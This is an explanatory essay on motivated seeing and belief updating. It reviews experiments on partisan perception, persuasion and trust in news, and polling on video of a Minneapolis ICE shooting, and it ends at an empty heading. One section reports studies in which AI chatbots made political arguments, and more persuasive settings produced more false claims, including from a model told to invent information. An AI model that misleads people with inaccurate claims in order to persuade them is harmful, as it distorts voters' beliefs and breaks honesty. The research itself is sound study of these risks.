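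Hastorf and Cantril then showed the same film of the game to 48 Dartmouth students and 49 Princeton students, who noted every rule violation they saw. The Dartmouth students counted an average of 4.3 violations by the Dartmouth team, and the Princeton students counted an average of 9.8.

Dartmouth students counted 4.4 infractions by the Princeton team, and Princeton students counted almost the same number, 4.2. People often cite the study as proof that fans see only the other side's fouls, but if that were so, the Dartmouth students should have counted many more Princeton infractions than the Princeton students did. The referees had penalised Dartmouth 70 yards and Princeton 25, which fits the Princeton students' count better.

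Hastorf and Cantril concluded that no single game existed "out there" for people to observe, because each student experienced only the events that mattered to his own purposes. Their data can be explained without this claim. Counting a foul means applying a rule, so two students could have seen the same tackle and disagreed about whether it came too late. The students had also read partisan accounts of the game before they watched the film. Even the paper's most striking case suggests that the viewers believed there was one game. A Dartmouth alumnus watched the film, could not find the infractions he had heard about, and sent a telegram asking for the missing part, which he thought would settle the matter.

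The students had not been randomly assigned to their colleges, so they may have differed in other ways. In *They Saw a Protest* (2012), Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues avoided this problem by changing what viewers believed about the film. Participants acted as jurors in a lawsuit by protesters against the police for breaking up a demonstration. The police said that the protesters had threatened people and blocked the way into a building. All the participants watched the same footage, but the researchers told half of them that the protesters opposed abortion and were outside a clinic, and the other half that the protesters opposed the military's ban on openly gay soldiers and were outside a campus recruitment centre. Kahan explains that the footage came from a Massachusetts demonstration against the Westboro church, and that judges and lawyers in a pretest believed whichever story they heard.

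The researchers had also classified participants by outlook. Hierarchical people accept differences of rank and authority that egalitarians want to reduce. Individualists think people should look after themselves, while communitarians give society more responsibility for its members. These are the shares who said the protesters had blocked pedestrians:

| Outlook | Told it was an abortion clinic | Told it was a recruitment centre |
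|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical communitarian | 39% | 74% |
| Egalitarian individualist | 76% | 45% |
| Hierarchical individualist | 62% | 83% |
| Egalitarian communitarian | 56% | 35% |

The differences within each row are the most informative, because the people in a row share an outlook and differ only in what the researchers told them. A general dislike of protesters, for example, could not explain why hierarchical communitarians were so much more likely to see blocking at the recruitment centre. Kahan and his co-authors begin their paper with Justice Antonin Scalia's remark that he was happy to let a videotape "speak for itself", but their jurors saw different things in the same video depending on how the researchers labelled the protest.

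But "blocking" is partly a matter of judgement. Two jurors may see a pedestrian step around a protester and disagree about whether the protester was blocking the way. Answers about whether protesters had screamed in people's faces showed a similar pattern, and that question depends less on how a juror defines the words. Still, the participants answered after the film, so the label could have affected what they saw, what they remembered or how they described it.

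### Wishes and ambiguous figures

Psychologists had tried before to isolate the effect of wishes on vision. In 1947, Jerome Bruner and Cecile Goodman asked children to adjust a circle of light until it matched the size of a coin. Poorer children made the circle larger than richer children did, supposedly because they valued money more. Critics replied that poorer children might be less familiar with coins or remember them badly. By the end of the 1950s, most researchers had lost interest.

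In *See What You Want to See* (2006), Balcetis and Dunning revived the question with ambiguous figures. They told students at Cornell University that a computer would decide whether they drank fresh orange juice or a lumpy, foul-smelling green smoothie. A letter meant juice for some students, and a number meant juice for others. The computer then showed a shape that could be read as either B or 13 for 0.4 seconds and appeared to crash. The experimenter asked, as if in passing, whether anything had come up on the screen.

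Among students who hoped for a letter, 72% said they saw a B and none said 13. Among those who hoped for a number, about 61% said 13 and 24% said B. The rest reported seeing nothing. These figures leave out 15 students who noticed that the shape was ambiguous, but counting them did not change the pattern.

The students might have lied to avoid the smoothie. To check, Balcetis and Dunning showed 28 other students a clear B or a clear 13, and all of them reported it correctly, even when it meant drinking the smoothie. In another experiment, they used a drawing that looks like either a horse's head or a seal, and filmed students' eyes with a hidden camera. After the drawing disappeared, students had to click a box marked "farm animal" or one marked "sea creature". Of those who hoped for a farm animal, 63% glanced first at the farm box and 14% at the sea box. Of those who hoped for a sea creature,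 31% glanced first at the farm box and 42% at the sea box.

A first glance is hard to fake, so this is good evidence that the students were sincere. It is weaker evidence about when the wish had its effect, because the boxes appeared a second and a half after the drawing, which is ample time to settle on an interpretation. Neither interpretation was a mistake, since the drawing resembles both animals. In these experiments, wishes affected which of two reasonable interpretations people saw. They made no difference when the figure was clear, and they never made anyone see something that was not there.

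### Separating what people see from what they report

In *Perceiving and desiring*, the philosopher Stokes (2011) describes football fans in English pubs watching a replay of an Arsenal defender blocking a shot. Arsenal fans said they could see the ball hit his head, which is legal, while Manchester United fans said they could see it hit his elbow, which is not. Stokes counts an experience as shaped by desire only if the desire affects it through a process entirely inside the mind. Seeing the sea because you wanted to and went to the coast doesn't count.

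The psychologists Chaz Firestone and Brian Scholl argued in 2016 that supposed effects of belief and desire on perception are nearly always effects on something else, such as judgement, attention or memory. All three could affect the fans in the pub. A fan may see a blur and judge that it was probably a header. He may watch the defender's head while his rival watches the elbow. Or he may see the contact clearly and remember it differently a moment later. Desire would have changed what he saw only if the ball looked different to him than to his rival while both were attending to the same part of the screen.

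The psychologist Yuan Chang Leong and colleagues tried to answer this kind of objection in a 2019 experiment. They showed thirty people pictures that blended a face with a scene, and paid them 10 cents each time they correctly said whether the face or the scene was stronger. Before each picture, a supposed teammate bet 40 cents on "face" or "scene", and the participant shared in the win or loss. The outcome of the bet depended on the picture, not on the participant's answer, so a biased answer could only lose them money. Participants still leaned towards the answer they hoped was true, and those who leaned furthest earned least. When an opponent placed the bet instead, participants leaned away from the opponent's choice, so the bias did not come from having just read the word "face" or "scene".

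To find out where the bias came from, Leong's team used a model that treats a decision as a running tally of evidence. Suppose the tally starts at 0, and a person answers "scene" when it reaches +10 and "face" when it reaches −10. A picture with slightly more scene in it adds 1 at each step on average, with a good deal of random variation. A wish to see a scene could act on the tally in two ways:

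- It could give the tally a head start of 2, so that the person needs less evidence before answering "scene". This would be a greater readiness to report, with no change in the evidence.
- It could add an extra 0.25 at each step, as if the picture contained more scene than it does. This would be a change in the sensory evidence.

Either way, the tally reaches +10 in about 8 steps instead of 10. But the head start adds 2 however long the person looks, whereas the extra evidence adds 1 after 4 steps and 3 after 12. A head start matters most for quick answers, while extra evidence also affects slow ones, so researchers can use the timing of people's answers to estimate how much of each there was. Leong's team found that a model with both effects fitted best, though only slightly better than one with extra evidence alone. Brain scans were consistent with this. Readiness to report was associated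 with activity in the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in reward, and the change in evidence with activity in visual areas that respond differently to faces and scenes. Leong and colleagues defend this approach in a later review, *A neurocomputational account of motivated seeing*, and propose that motivation biases both perception and action through distinct brain systems.

However, the model may not separate seeing from reporting as cleanly as it seems to. In *Humans strategically shift decision bias by flexibly adjusting sensory evidence accumulation*, researchers asked 16 people to press a button whenever a square appeared in a rapid stream of patterns. When participants adopted a policy of reporting squares more readily, evidence for "square" built up faster in the model. If a deliberate policy can do this, faster accumulation does not prove that the picture looked any different.

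Wolf, Lappe and Riddell (2026), in *Motivation biases behavior but not perception*, used eye movements to measure perception without relying on what people say. When the eyes follow a moving dot, their speed reflects how fast the dot seems to be moving. Twenty participants watched one dot and then another, and said which was faster. One answer, such as "the first", earned 10 cents if correct, and the other earned 1 cent. Participants' answers shifted towards the better-paid option, but their eye speed showed no such bias.

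In their other experiments, Wolf and colleagues found real changes in perception, but only when people could choose where to look. With pictures such as the horse and seal, people tended to look at different features depending on which animal they were trying to see. The researchers conclude that motivation changes where people look and how they respond, but not how they perceive.

Their experiment with the dots does not quite refute Leong's. They paid for an answer, so anyone unsure had a reason to name the more valuable dot. Leong's participants had no such reason, since their bonus depended only on the picture. It would be useful to know whether the eyes also stay unbiased when people *hope* that one dot is faster. For now, the evidence that wishes affect what people report and where they look is much stronger than the evidence that wishes alter vision itself.

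### Why the difference matters

If the fans in the pub have misjudged a blur, they can watch the replay in slow motion and correct themselves. If they were looking at different parts of the defender, one can say "watch his elbow". But if a fan's wish makes the ball look as though it hits the defender's head, it will probably look that way on every replay, and each viewing will seem to confirm the last. Trying harder wouldn't help him, just as it doesn't make the Müller-Lyer lines look equal. He could still discover the error by measuring the angle at which the ball flew off, for example, or by asking viewers who don't care who wins.

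The remedy for a biased judgement also depends on whether people see different things or only judge them differently. Jurors who disagree about "blocking" might agree about how long a pedestrian had to stop, and could then argue openly about whether that was long enough to count as blocking. They can't fall back on simpler facts in this way if they literally saw the pedestrian do different things.

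### The killing of Renee Good

On 7 January 2026 Jonathan Ross, an agent of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), shot and killed Renee Good, 37, in her car in Minneapolis. Bystanders filmed it. According to FactCheck.org's *Politicians Reach Different Conclusions on Minnesota Shooting Video* (2026), the early footage shows one officer reaching for the driver's door while another walks round to the front of the car. In less than five seconds the car backs up and moves forward, and the officer in front draws his gun and fires while moving to the side.

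President Donald Trump wrote that Good had run the officer over. Minneapolis Mayor Jacob Frey watched the video and said an agent had used his power recklessly and killed someone. A closer video showed that the car had not run over the agent, but did not make clear whether the car had struck him. Seth Stoughton, a law professor who studies policing, told FactCheck.org that viewers can disagree about the facts, such as whether the agent was in front of the car or beside it. They can also agree about where he stood but disagree about whether he was in danger.

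Republicans and Democrats disagreed about both what Good's car did and what she intended. In a YouGov poll taken from 16 to 19 January (YouGov, 2026), 67% of Republicans and 13% of Democrats thought her car had hit an agent, and 53% of Republicans and 3% of Democrats thought she was trying to run an agent over. The gap was slightly wider on the physical question than on her intentions, which no video could show directly. So the parties disagreed about what happened, not just about how to describe it, even though 71% of Republicans and 78% of Democrats said they had seen video of the shooting.

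The poll also contained an experiment. Before asking about the shooting, YouGov asked a random half of the respondents whether they would watch two short videos of it. The table compares those who watched with those who did not get the option:

| Answer | Group | No option to watch | Watched the videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good did not follow orders | Democrats | 27% | 47% |
| | Independents | 45% | 65% |
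| Good did not threaten agents | Republicans | 9% | 24% |
| | Independents | 46% | 60% |
| Good was not trying to run over an agent | Republicans | 14% | 23% |
| | Independents | 49% | 61% |
| The shooting was not justified | Republicans | 16% | 24% |
| | Independents | 53% | 64% |

Some Democrats and some Republicans moved towards the other side's account. This is not evidence of parallel updating, in which opponents move the same way by similar amounts, because the two parties were compared on different questions. Large gaps also remained. Three quarters of the Republicans who had just watched the videos still did not say that the shooting was unjustified.

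The comparison is imperfect because it leaves out the people who declined to watch, about 7% of Republicans and 11% of Democrats, who may have held firmer opinions than the rest. But refusals cannot explain the largest shifts. Even if none of the Republicans who declined would have said that Good made no threat, the share among all Republicans asked would be 0.93 × 24%, or about 22%, compared with 9% in the other half. For Democrats who said that she did not follow orders, the same calculation gives about 42%, compared with 27%. The shift among Republicans on whether the shooting was justified shrinks to about six points, which could more easily be chance in part of a single poll.

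YouGov also looked separately at people who had seen footage before the survey. Among the Republicans in this group, 24% of those who watched again said that Good did not threaten anyone, compared with 6% of those not given the option. Watching again therefore seems to have changed how some of them saw the event, which would be surprising if loyalty had fixed what they saw. They may have forgotten details, or first seen a different clip with a commentator explaining what to notice.

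A few days earlier, the same polling company's data had seemed to show the opposite. In the Minnesota Star Tribune's *Why videos of ICE in Minnesota are a 'breakthrough moment' online* (2026), the YouGov journalist David Montgomery said that the video was making Democrats more convinced that the shooting was unjustified and having the reverse effect on Republicans. He appears to have been comparing people who had already seen the video with people who hadn't. But people who follow politics closely are probably both more partisan and more likely to have seen it, so the two groups would differ even if the footage had changed nobody's mind. The later poll's random assignment makes it much better evidence about the footage itself. The article also reports that people on both sides were sharing the same clips and arguing that the images supported them. Watching a clip in that setting might harden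 opinions even if watching it in a survey softens them.

### Does a wishful experience justify belief?

In *How is wishful seeing like wishful thinking?*, the philosopher Susanna Siegel asks whether a person should believe her eyes if desire sometimes shapes experience. In her example, Jill wants Jack to be happy, so his neutral face looks happy to her. From Jill's point of view, it seems reasonable to conclude that he is happy. But it also seems odd that an experience produced by her own wish could give her evidence of his happiness.

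Siegel thinks the experience gives Jill less support than an ordinary one would. Wishful thinking makes beliefs unreasonable, and she argues that desires can influence experiences in the same ways they influence beliefs. One of those ways is selection. Jill might notice Jack's bouncy step and miss his furrowed brow, just as someone might look only for evidence for what she wants to believe. So even if Wolf and colleagues are right that motivation works through gaze, Jill's experience might still give her less support.

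Robert Long disagrees in *How wishful seeing is not like wishful thinking* (2018). He considers two possible reasons why wishful thinking is irrational. The first is that the wishful thinker believes something without adequate evidence. But people do not form experiences in response to evidence, so Jill's experience cannot have that fault. The second is that desire influences the belief. Long argues that this influence is not a fault in itself, and even Siegel grants that many sound beliefs depend on desires. For example, someone's hope that a theory is true may lead her to look for evidence and find it.

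People deciding whether to believe a witness can avoid much of this dispute. Suppose a neutral viewer of the football replay reports a header 90% of the time when the ball hit the defender's head and 10% of the time when it hit his elbow, so her report of a header has a likelihood ratio of 9. An Arsenal fan might also report 90% of real headers, but report a header 60% of the time when the ball hit the elbow. His likelihood ratio is only 1.5, whether his wish affected his vision, his gaze or his choice of words. Other people should discount his report accordingly, and so should he if he learns how often he is wrong. Siegel and Long's disagreement matters most for the fan who doesn't know that his wishes are affecting him.

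### What evidence would settle the question

To show that desire changes vision itself, researchers would need to give people different wishes at random and reward them according to what is really there, as Leong's team did. They would also need to keep everyone's eyes and attention on the same place, and measure a response that people do not choose, such as how fast their eyes follow a dot. A bias that persisted under these conditions, and returned each time people looked again, would be strong evidence of wishful seeing. If it vanished once everyone looked at the same place, the cause would be attention. If it appeared in people's answers but not in their eye movements, the likely cause would be judgement or reporting.

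Researchers cannot assign people to political parties, but they can use better questions and comparisons to study events like the one in Minneapolis. They could ask Democrats and Republicans the same questions about physical details, such as which way the car's front wheels pointed when the agent first fired, and pay for answers that match a reconstruction from several synchronised cameras. They could also track where viewers look and include people who decline to watch in the comparison. If the two parties agreed about the wheels but not about whether Good threatened anyone, they would have seen the same event and judged it differently. If they still disagreed about the wheels after looking at the same frames and being offered money for a correct answer, there would be much stronger evidence that they saw different things.

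## Does the same evidence bring opponents closer together?

People who agree about what a film or a meter shows can still draw opposite lessons from it. For decades many psychologists and political scientists thought this normally happened when people saw political evidence, largely because of a 1979 experiment by the psychologists Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper. They had 48 students, some who supported the death penalty and some who opposed it, read two conflicting studies of whether executions deter murder. Each group thought the study it agreed with was better conducted, a tendency psychologists call biased assimilation. Both groups also said they held their original views more strongly after reading the studies.

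The experiment by Lord and his colleagues is weaker evidence of polarization than it seems, because they asked the students how their views had changed instead of measuring those views before and after. A student who has just criticized an unwelcome study may feel more certain and report a change, even if she would have rated the death penalty the same both times. All the students also read both studies, so the researchers could not compare them with similar students who had read neither.

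In 2010 the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler claimed that correcting a mistake can strengthen people's belief in it. They showed people versions of a mock news article, some with a correction saying that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction just before the 2003 invasion. Conservatives who read the correction were more likely to believe that Iraq had these weapons than conservatives who didn't. Researchers called this the backfire effect. In 2019 Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter published tests of corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,000 participants, and found none that backfired. They had chosen divisive issues where a backfire seemed likely, so the Iraq result was probably an exception or an accident.

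### Parallel movement

Coppock (2019), in *Persuasion in Parallel*, argues that people with very different politics respond to persuasive information by moving in the same direction and by about the same amount. His evidence comes from experiments that randomly assign who sees the information, so he doesn't have to rely on people's own accounts of how their views changed. He reports three original experiments, repeats five by other researchers and reanalyses five more. With Andrew Guess, he also repeated the death-penalty study. He never found information that moved one group towards its conclusion and another away from it.

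In one experiment, about 1,000 Americans rated their support for a flat income tax from 1 to 7. Some first read a newspaper article by Senator Rand Paul, who proposed a rate of 14.5% and called the tax authorities a "rogue agency". Among those who did not read it, Republicans' ratings were more than a point higher than Democrats'. In a second sample, made up of policy professionals, the gap was about 2.5 points. In both samples, the article raised support by between half a point and a full point among Democrats and Republicans alike.

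These results are compatible with biased assimilation, because people can dislike an argument and still be influenced by it. Coppock imagines a progressive whose uncle argues at Thanksgiving for a wall on the Mexican border. She leaves the table furious with him and slightly more opposed to the wall, but a little more willing to spend money on other border security. A researcher who asked only what she thought of her uncle's arguments would think they had failed completely.

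The effects are usually small, around 5 points on a 100-point scale, and between a third and a half of the effect remains after ten days. The odds calculation predicts roughly this pattern of small parallel shifts for people who interpret weak evidence in the same way. A report with a likelihood ratio of 1.3 would raise the probability from 0.20 to 0.25 for people upstream and from 0.80 to 0.84 for people downstream. Opponents with different background beliefs can rationally move apart, but Coppock's experiments suggest that ordinary political messages rarely have this effect.

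When an argument moves both sides by the same amount, the gap between them stays the same. Suppose average support for opening the dam's gates is 80 out of 100 downstream and 20 upstream, and a good argument adds 5 points in each town. Support is now 85 and 25, so the gap is still 60 points. An equally good argument for keeping the gates shut would return support to 80 and 20. If people downstream mostly hear arguments for opening the gates and people upstream mostly hear arguments against, the gap will widen, even though both towns respond to every argument in the same way. Researchers cannot detect this with an experiment that shows both sides the same message.

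### Hostile settings

Some experiments found that opponents moved apart. In a 2018 experiment, Democrats and Republicans who received messages from the other side on Twitter became more committed to their own. Kim (2025), in *Evidence Can Change Partisan Minds but Less So in Hostile Contexts*, suggests that such studies exposed people to hostility as well as information, and tests this idea in two experiments with 6,020 participants in total.

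In the first experiment, 1,514 Americans read either an unrelated message or one of four articles about the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health care law. Two articles presented evidence that the law was slowing the growth of health costs, and two presented evidence that the law was speeding it up. In each pair, one article gave strong evidence and the other weak. Members of both parties moved towards whichever conclusion they read, and strong evidence moved them further. On average, the articles narrowed the gap between the parties' attitudes to the law by about 4 points out of 100. Kim surveyed many of the participants again after about 80 and 160 days. The effects had mostly disappeared by then, but people had forgotten welcome information just as readily as unwelcome information.

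The second experiment, with 4,506 people, added hostility. Before reading about the law, some partisans wrote about what dissatisfied them about their own party, while others wrote about why they preferred their party and what they disliked about the other. Some then read a civil article, and others read one that made the same case with insults, such as calling Republicans in Washington "idiotic".

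When partisans had criticised their own party in a writing task and then read a civil article, unwelcome information moved their attitudes by 6 points and welcome information by 4, so the parties ended up slightly closer together. When the writing task, the article or both were hostile, unwelcome information moved them by 3 points and welcome information by 7. In those cases, Democrats and Republicans who read the same article ended up about 5 points further apart than if they had not read it. On average, both sides still moved in the direction of the evidence, but the gap grew because one side moved further than the other.

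Kim randomly assigned who met with hostility, so the results are good evidence that hostility itself changes how people respond. But the participants were online volunteers, and both experiments concerned a single law. A further experiment on the economy also found that opponents moved in parallel or closer together, but it did not vary hostility. Kim did not follow up with participants in the second experiment, so it is unclear whether the wider gap lasted.

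### Conversations with AI persuaders

In December 2025 two teams published experiments on persuasion by AI chatbots, which were usually civil and never ran out of arguments. In *Nature*, Lin and colleagues described conversations between voters and chatbots before three national elections. Each chatbot supported one candidate, and the researchers instructed it to be respectful and to use facts. Participants knew that it would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025).

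| | United States | Canada | Poland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 2,306 | More than 1,500 | More than 2,100 |
| Election | Presidential, 2024 | Federal, April 2025 | Presidential, May 2025 |
| Candidates | Harris and Trump | Carney and Poilievre | Trzaskowski and Nawrocki |
| Shift among opponents, out of 100 | Almost 4 (Trump supporters, towards Harris) | Up to about 10 | Up to about 10 |

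The Star's *Studies* (2025) reports these shifts. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary in *Nature* by Vargiu and Nai (2025), puts the average American effect at 2 to 3 points. About a third of it remained a month later. The chatbots influenced a candidate's opponents more than existing supporters, so each conversation tended to bring the two camps closer. Part of the reason may be that someone who already gives a candidate 95 out of 100 has little room to move up.

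When the researchers stopped the Canadian chatbots from using facts and data, the effect fell by more than half, according to the news service Science in Poland. But some of the chatbots' factual claims were inaccurate, and in all three countries the chatbots that supported right-leaning candidates made more of these inaccurate claims.

The other team, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), published *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* in *Science*. They had 19 AI models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults, and gave the models different instructions, such as telling stories, appealing to the listener's moral values or providing information. A model told to provide facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for one told only to be as persuasive as possible. A model told to appeal to moral values moved people less than either.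 One month after talking to GPT-4o, one of the models, people retained between 36% and 42% of the initial effect.

Hackenburg and colleagues also checked more than 466,000 of the models' claims, with an AI fact-checker whose ratings closely matched those of professionals. Overall, 81% were accurate, but accuracy fell as the models packed in more information. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate when it had instructions to provide information, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers also estimated what would happen if somebody combined the most persuasive settings:

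| | Average setting | Most persuasive settings |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in opinion, all participants | 9.4 points | 15.9 points |
| Shift among people who initially disagreed | 15.2 points | 26.5 points |
| Claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.1 |
| Share of claims that were inaccurate | 16.0% | 29.7% |

Multiplying the last two rows gives roughly one false claim per conversation in the average setting and between six and seven in the most persuasive one. The number of accurate claims also rises, from about 5 to about 15. A listener would have no easy way to tell the accurate claims from the false ones.

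The falsehoods do not seem to be what persuaded people. When the team told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. David Rand, who worked on both studies, said in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth." A model pushed to make more claims may run out of accurate ones.

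### Why AI out-persuaded experts

If more information makes a case more persuasive, AI should have an advantage over humans, who type slowly. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested this in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people (*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, 2026). The human persuaders included championship debaters, who had researched the issues in advance and could win prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows how far each kind of persuader moved people's views on British political issues, compared with a chat about a neutral topic.

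| Persuader | Average shift, in points |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Championship debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI held to the debaters' speed and length | About 10 |
| AI without limits | About 13 |

The AI normally answered in less than a second with almost 300 words, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' pace and length, it only tied with the debaters they had coached. The limits also cut its factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across all the kinds of persuader, the average number of claims closely predicted how far people's views moved, and was a better predictor than the number of accurate claims. People who heard a larger share of false claims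 were hardly any more likely to think their partner had made things up.

The number of claims probably explains most of the AI's advantage, but it cannot explain all of it. Coaching raised the debaters' claims by 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies a total of only four or five. The slowed AI made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters but persuaded people no better. The limits also gave people more time to think of objections between messages, so the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of more information from the effect of less time to question it.

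The AI also raised more money than professional fundraisers did. When people could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, the AI increased donations by 21 pence compared with a neutral chat, and the fundraisers increased them by about 7 pence. But most of the effects faded. Hackenburg and colleagues questioned 2,782 of the people who had discussed political issues in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect on this group had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. In a separate follow-up, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

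### Persuasion outside experiments

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, accepts that AI is highly persuasive in experiments but sees no sign that it persuades people elsewhere. He points to the American midterm elections of November 2026, in which campaigns spent at least 187 million dollars on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans spent about 90% of that money, yet polls in key races underestimated Democrats by about four points. One campaign that used chatbots to send text messages got replies from only 1.7% of the voters it targeted. OpenAI's first report on foreign propaganda made with its models covered five operations, none of which gained much of a real audience.

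The low reply rate is his best evidence. Even if every voter who replied had moved by 10 points, the average shift among all the voters the campaign targeted would have been only 0.17 points. Unlike most voters, participants in experiments have agreed to pay attention for ten minutes or more. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, also doubts that AI's advantage over professionals extends beyond the laboratory.

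The election results are less informative. Republicans might have done even worse without the advertisements, polls can be wrong for many reasons, and an effect of a fraction of a point would be too small to detect in a national result. Advertisements also differ from conversations, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversations with AI persuaded people 41% to 52% more than a written message did. So Tadepalli's evidence counts against large effects from campaign texts and advertisements, but it is weak evidence about the many people who choose to ask a chatbot about politics and are already paying attention to its answer.

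### Moving, converging and getting closer to the truth

These studies often treat three questions as one: whether people change their beliefs, whether their beliefs get closer together, and whether their beliefs get closer to the truth. The answers can differ. Suppose the dam did kill the fish, and the towns start from their original priors of 0.80 and 0.20.

| What happens | Downstream | Upstream | Gap | Who gets closer to the truth? |
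|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both respond equally to a sound report | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.60 | Both towns |
| They read the same report in a hostile setting | 0.87 | 0.23 | 0.64 | Both towns |
| They split the difference | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | Upstream only |
| Both respond equally to a misleading report | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.60 | Neither town |

The hostile setting, which follows the pattern Kim found, widens the gap even though both towns become more accurate. Splitting the difference removes the gap but makes one town less accurate.

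The experiments clearly show that most people shift a little in the direction of what they read or hear. Whether opponents move closer together depends on the setting and on who hears what. There is much less evidence on whether people move closer to the truth, partly because most of the experiments measured attitudes, such as support for a policy or a candidate, rather than beliefs. The AI studies checked whether the persuader's claims were accurate, but not whether listeners' beliefs became more accurate. Even accurate evidence does not guarantee movement toward the truth. Kim based both of the strong articles about health costs on real research findings, and they moved readers in opposite directions.

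To answer all three questions, researchers could recruit people from both sides of a dispute and ask them for probabilities on factual questions whose answers the researchers know but the public does not yet. The truth should favour each side on about half of the questions, because otherwise a general drift towards one side would look like learning. For each question, researchers would randomly assign participants to see no evidence, a representative selection or a misleading one, in either a civil or a hostile setting. In each condition, people on both sides would have to receive exactly the same material.

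Researchers would then ask for the probabilities again, without asking anyone whether they had changed their mind. They would measure movement by the average change compared with people who saw no evidence, and convergence by the difference between the two sides' averages. They could measure each person's error by squaring the difference between that person's probability and the right answer, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. If the dam is to blame, someone who moves from 0.20 to 0.50 reduces their error from 0.64 to 0.25, while someone who moves from 0.80 to 0.50 increases theirs from 0.04 to 0.25. Researchers should report the two sides separately, because the average error of these two people falls even though one of them has moved away from the truth.

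The experiment would have to be large. With two sides of equal size, detecting a 3-point difference between their responses takes about four times as many people as detecting an overall 3-point shift. It should also follow participants for several months, since much of the effect disappears in that time. To learn what would happen outside the laboratory, researchers could offer some people the evidence without requiring them to look at it, as YouGov did with the Minneapolis videos, and include everyone who received the offer in the analysis, even those who refused to look.

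## Is resistance to evidence driven by motive or by prior belief?

Someone who dismisses an unwelcome report may be protecting a conclusion she likes, or she may have learned something earlier that gives her good reason to doubt the report. The two people often behave the same way, but they call for different responses. Better evidence can persuade someone whose doubts come from earlier evidence, but it may do little for someone who discounts whatever she doesn't want to hear.

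### Why motive and prior belief look alike

Suppose a biologist reports that the dam killed the fish, and a pollster asks two people upstream, Ann and Ben, whether the biologist is reliable. Before the report, both put the probability that the biologist was reliable at 0.50. They also agree that a reliable biologist would name the true cause, and that an unreliable one would blame the dam half the time, whatever the cause.

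Ann has measured the river's oxygen for years, and from her records she puts the probability that the dam is to blame at 0.20. She therefore expected a reliable biologist to blame the dam with probability 0.20, and an unreliable one to do so with probability 0.50. The biologist's report blames the dam, so the likelihood ratio for the biologist being reliable is 0.20/0.50, or 0.40. Ann's odds that the biologist is reliable fall from 1 to 0.40, which is a probability of 0.29.

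Ben has no records and puts the probability that the dam is to blame at 0.50. He expected either kind of biologist to blame it half the time, so the report should not change his view of the biologist. But he wants the dam to be harmless, and this wish acts as a motive factor of 0.40, so he also ends up at 0.29.

The pollster could detect Ben's motive by asking him and Ann about the dam before the report came out, since a prior of 0.50 gives Ben no reason to doubt the biologist. This would not work if Ben's wishes had already lowered his prior to 0.20, because he would give the same answers as Ann both before and after the report. Experiments can therefore detect a motive much more easily when it distorts how people handle new evidence than when it shaped their opinions long ago.

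Druckman and McGrath (2018), in *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning In Climate Change Preference Formation*, examine this problem in research on climate change. It also affects two of the most common experiments on political bias. In one, researchers describe the same scientific methods but vary whether the conclusion is welcome or unwelcome. In the other, they attribute the same information to one party or the other. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, object that these changes affect more than the motive. For a Democrat, a report that gun control failed is unwelcome, but it also conflicts with most of what she has read about guns. Kim repeats an analogy from the 1979 death-penalty paper: a cancer specialist may dismiss news of a herbal cure because of what she knows about cancer, not because she hopes the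 herbs won't work.

### News that should teach people nothing

Thaler designed an experiment in which prior beliefs should make no difference. He asked Americans factual questions with numerical answers. One question gave the murder rate in 2008, before Barack Obama became president, as 54 per million, and asked for the rate in 2016. Participants guessed a number that they thought the true answer was equally likely to be above or below. They then saw a message saying that the answer was higher than their guess, or that it was lower. The message came from either "True News", which was always right, or "Fake News", which was always wrong. Participants had to say how likely it was that the message came from True News.

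Someone who guesses 50 has said that the answer is as likely to be above 50 as below it. From her point of view, True News and Fake News each had a 0.50 probability of sending "higher", so the message has a likelihood ratio of 1 and gives her no evidence about its source. This is true however unusual her beliefs are, because the message always compares the answer with her own guess. But a Republican who wants to believe that murder rose under Obama may still trust "higher" more than "lower".

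Thaler analysed the answers of 987 people who passed his attention checks. Those who preferred one party trusted messages that suited it about 9 percentage points more than messages that suited the other party. Their trust in messages on neutral subjects, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States, fell in between. The bias appeared on eight of nine political topics and was larger among stronger partisans. Thaler found it again in a new sample a year later. The 9-point gap amounts to a motive factor of roughly 1.2 on the odds in each direction.

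On political topics, people also trusted Fake News about 6 points more than True News. Fake News always pushed people further from the truth, for example by telling someone whose guess was too high that the answer was even higher. Thaler argues that the wishes that produced the original mistake also made the false message attractive.

When Thaler let half of the participants revise their guesses, they were more likely to follow a message that suited their party. This suggests that they weren't just making a partisan statement, since they could have done that with their first guess. It is harder to rule out that the first guesses were hasty. If a second look at the question reminded people of facts that favoured their side, they would lean towards the welcome message even without a motive to believe it.

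### Loyalty to an invented team

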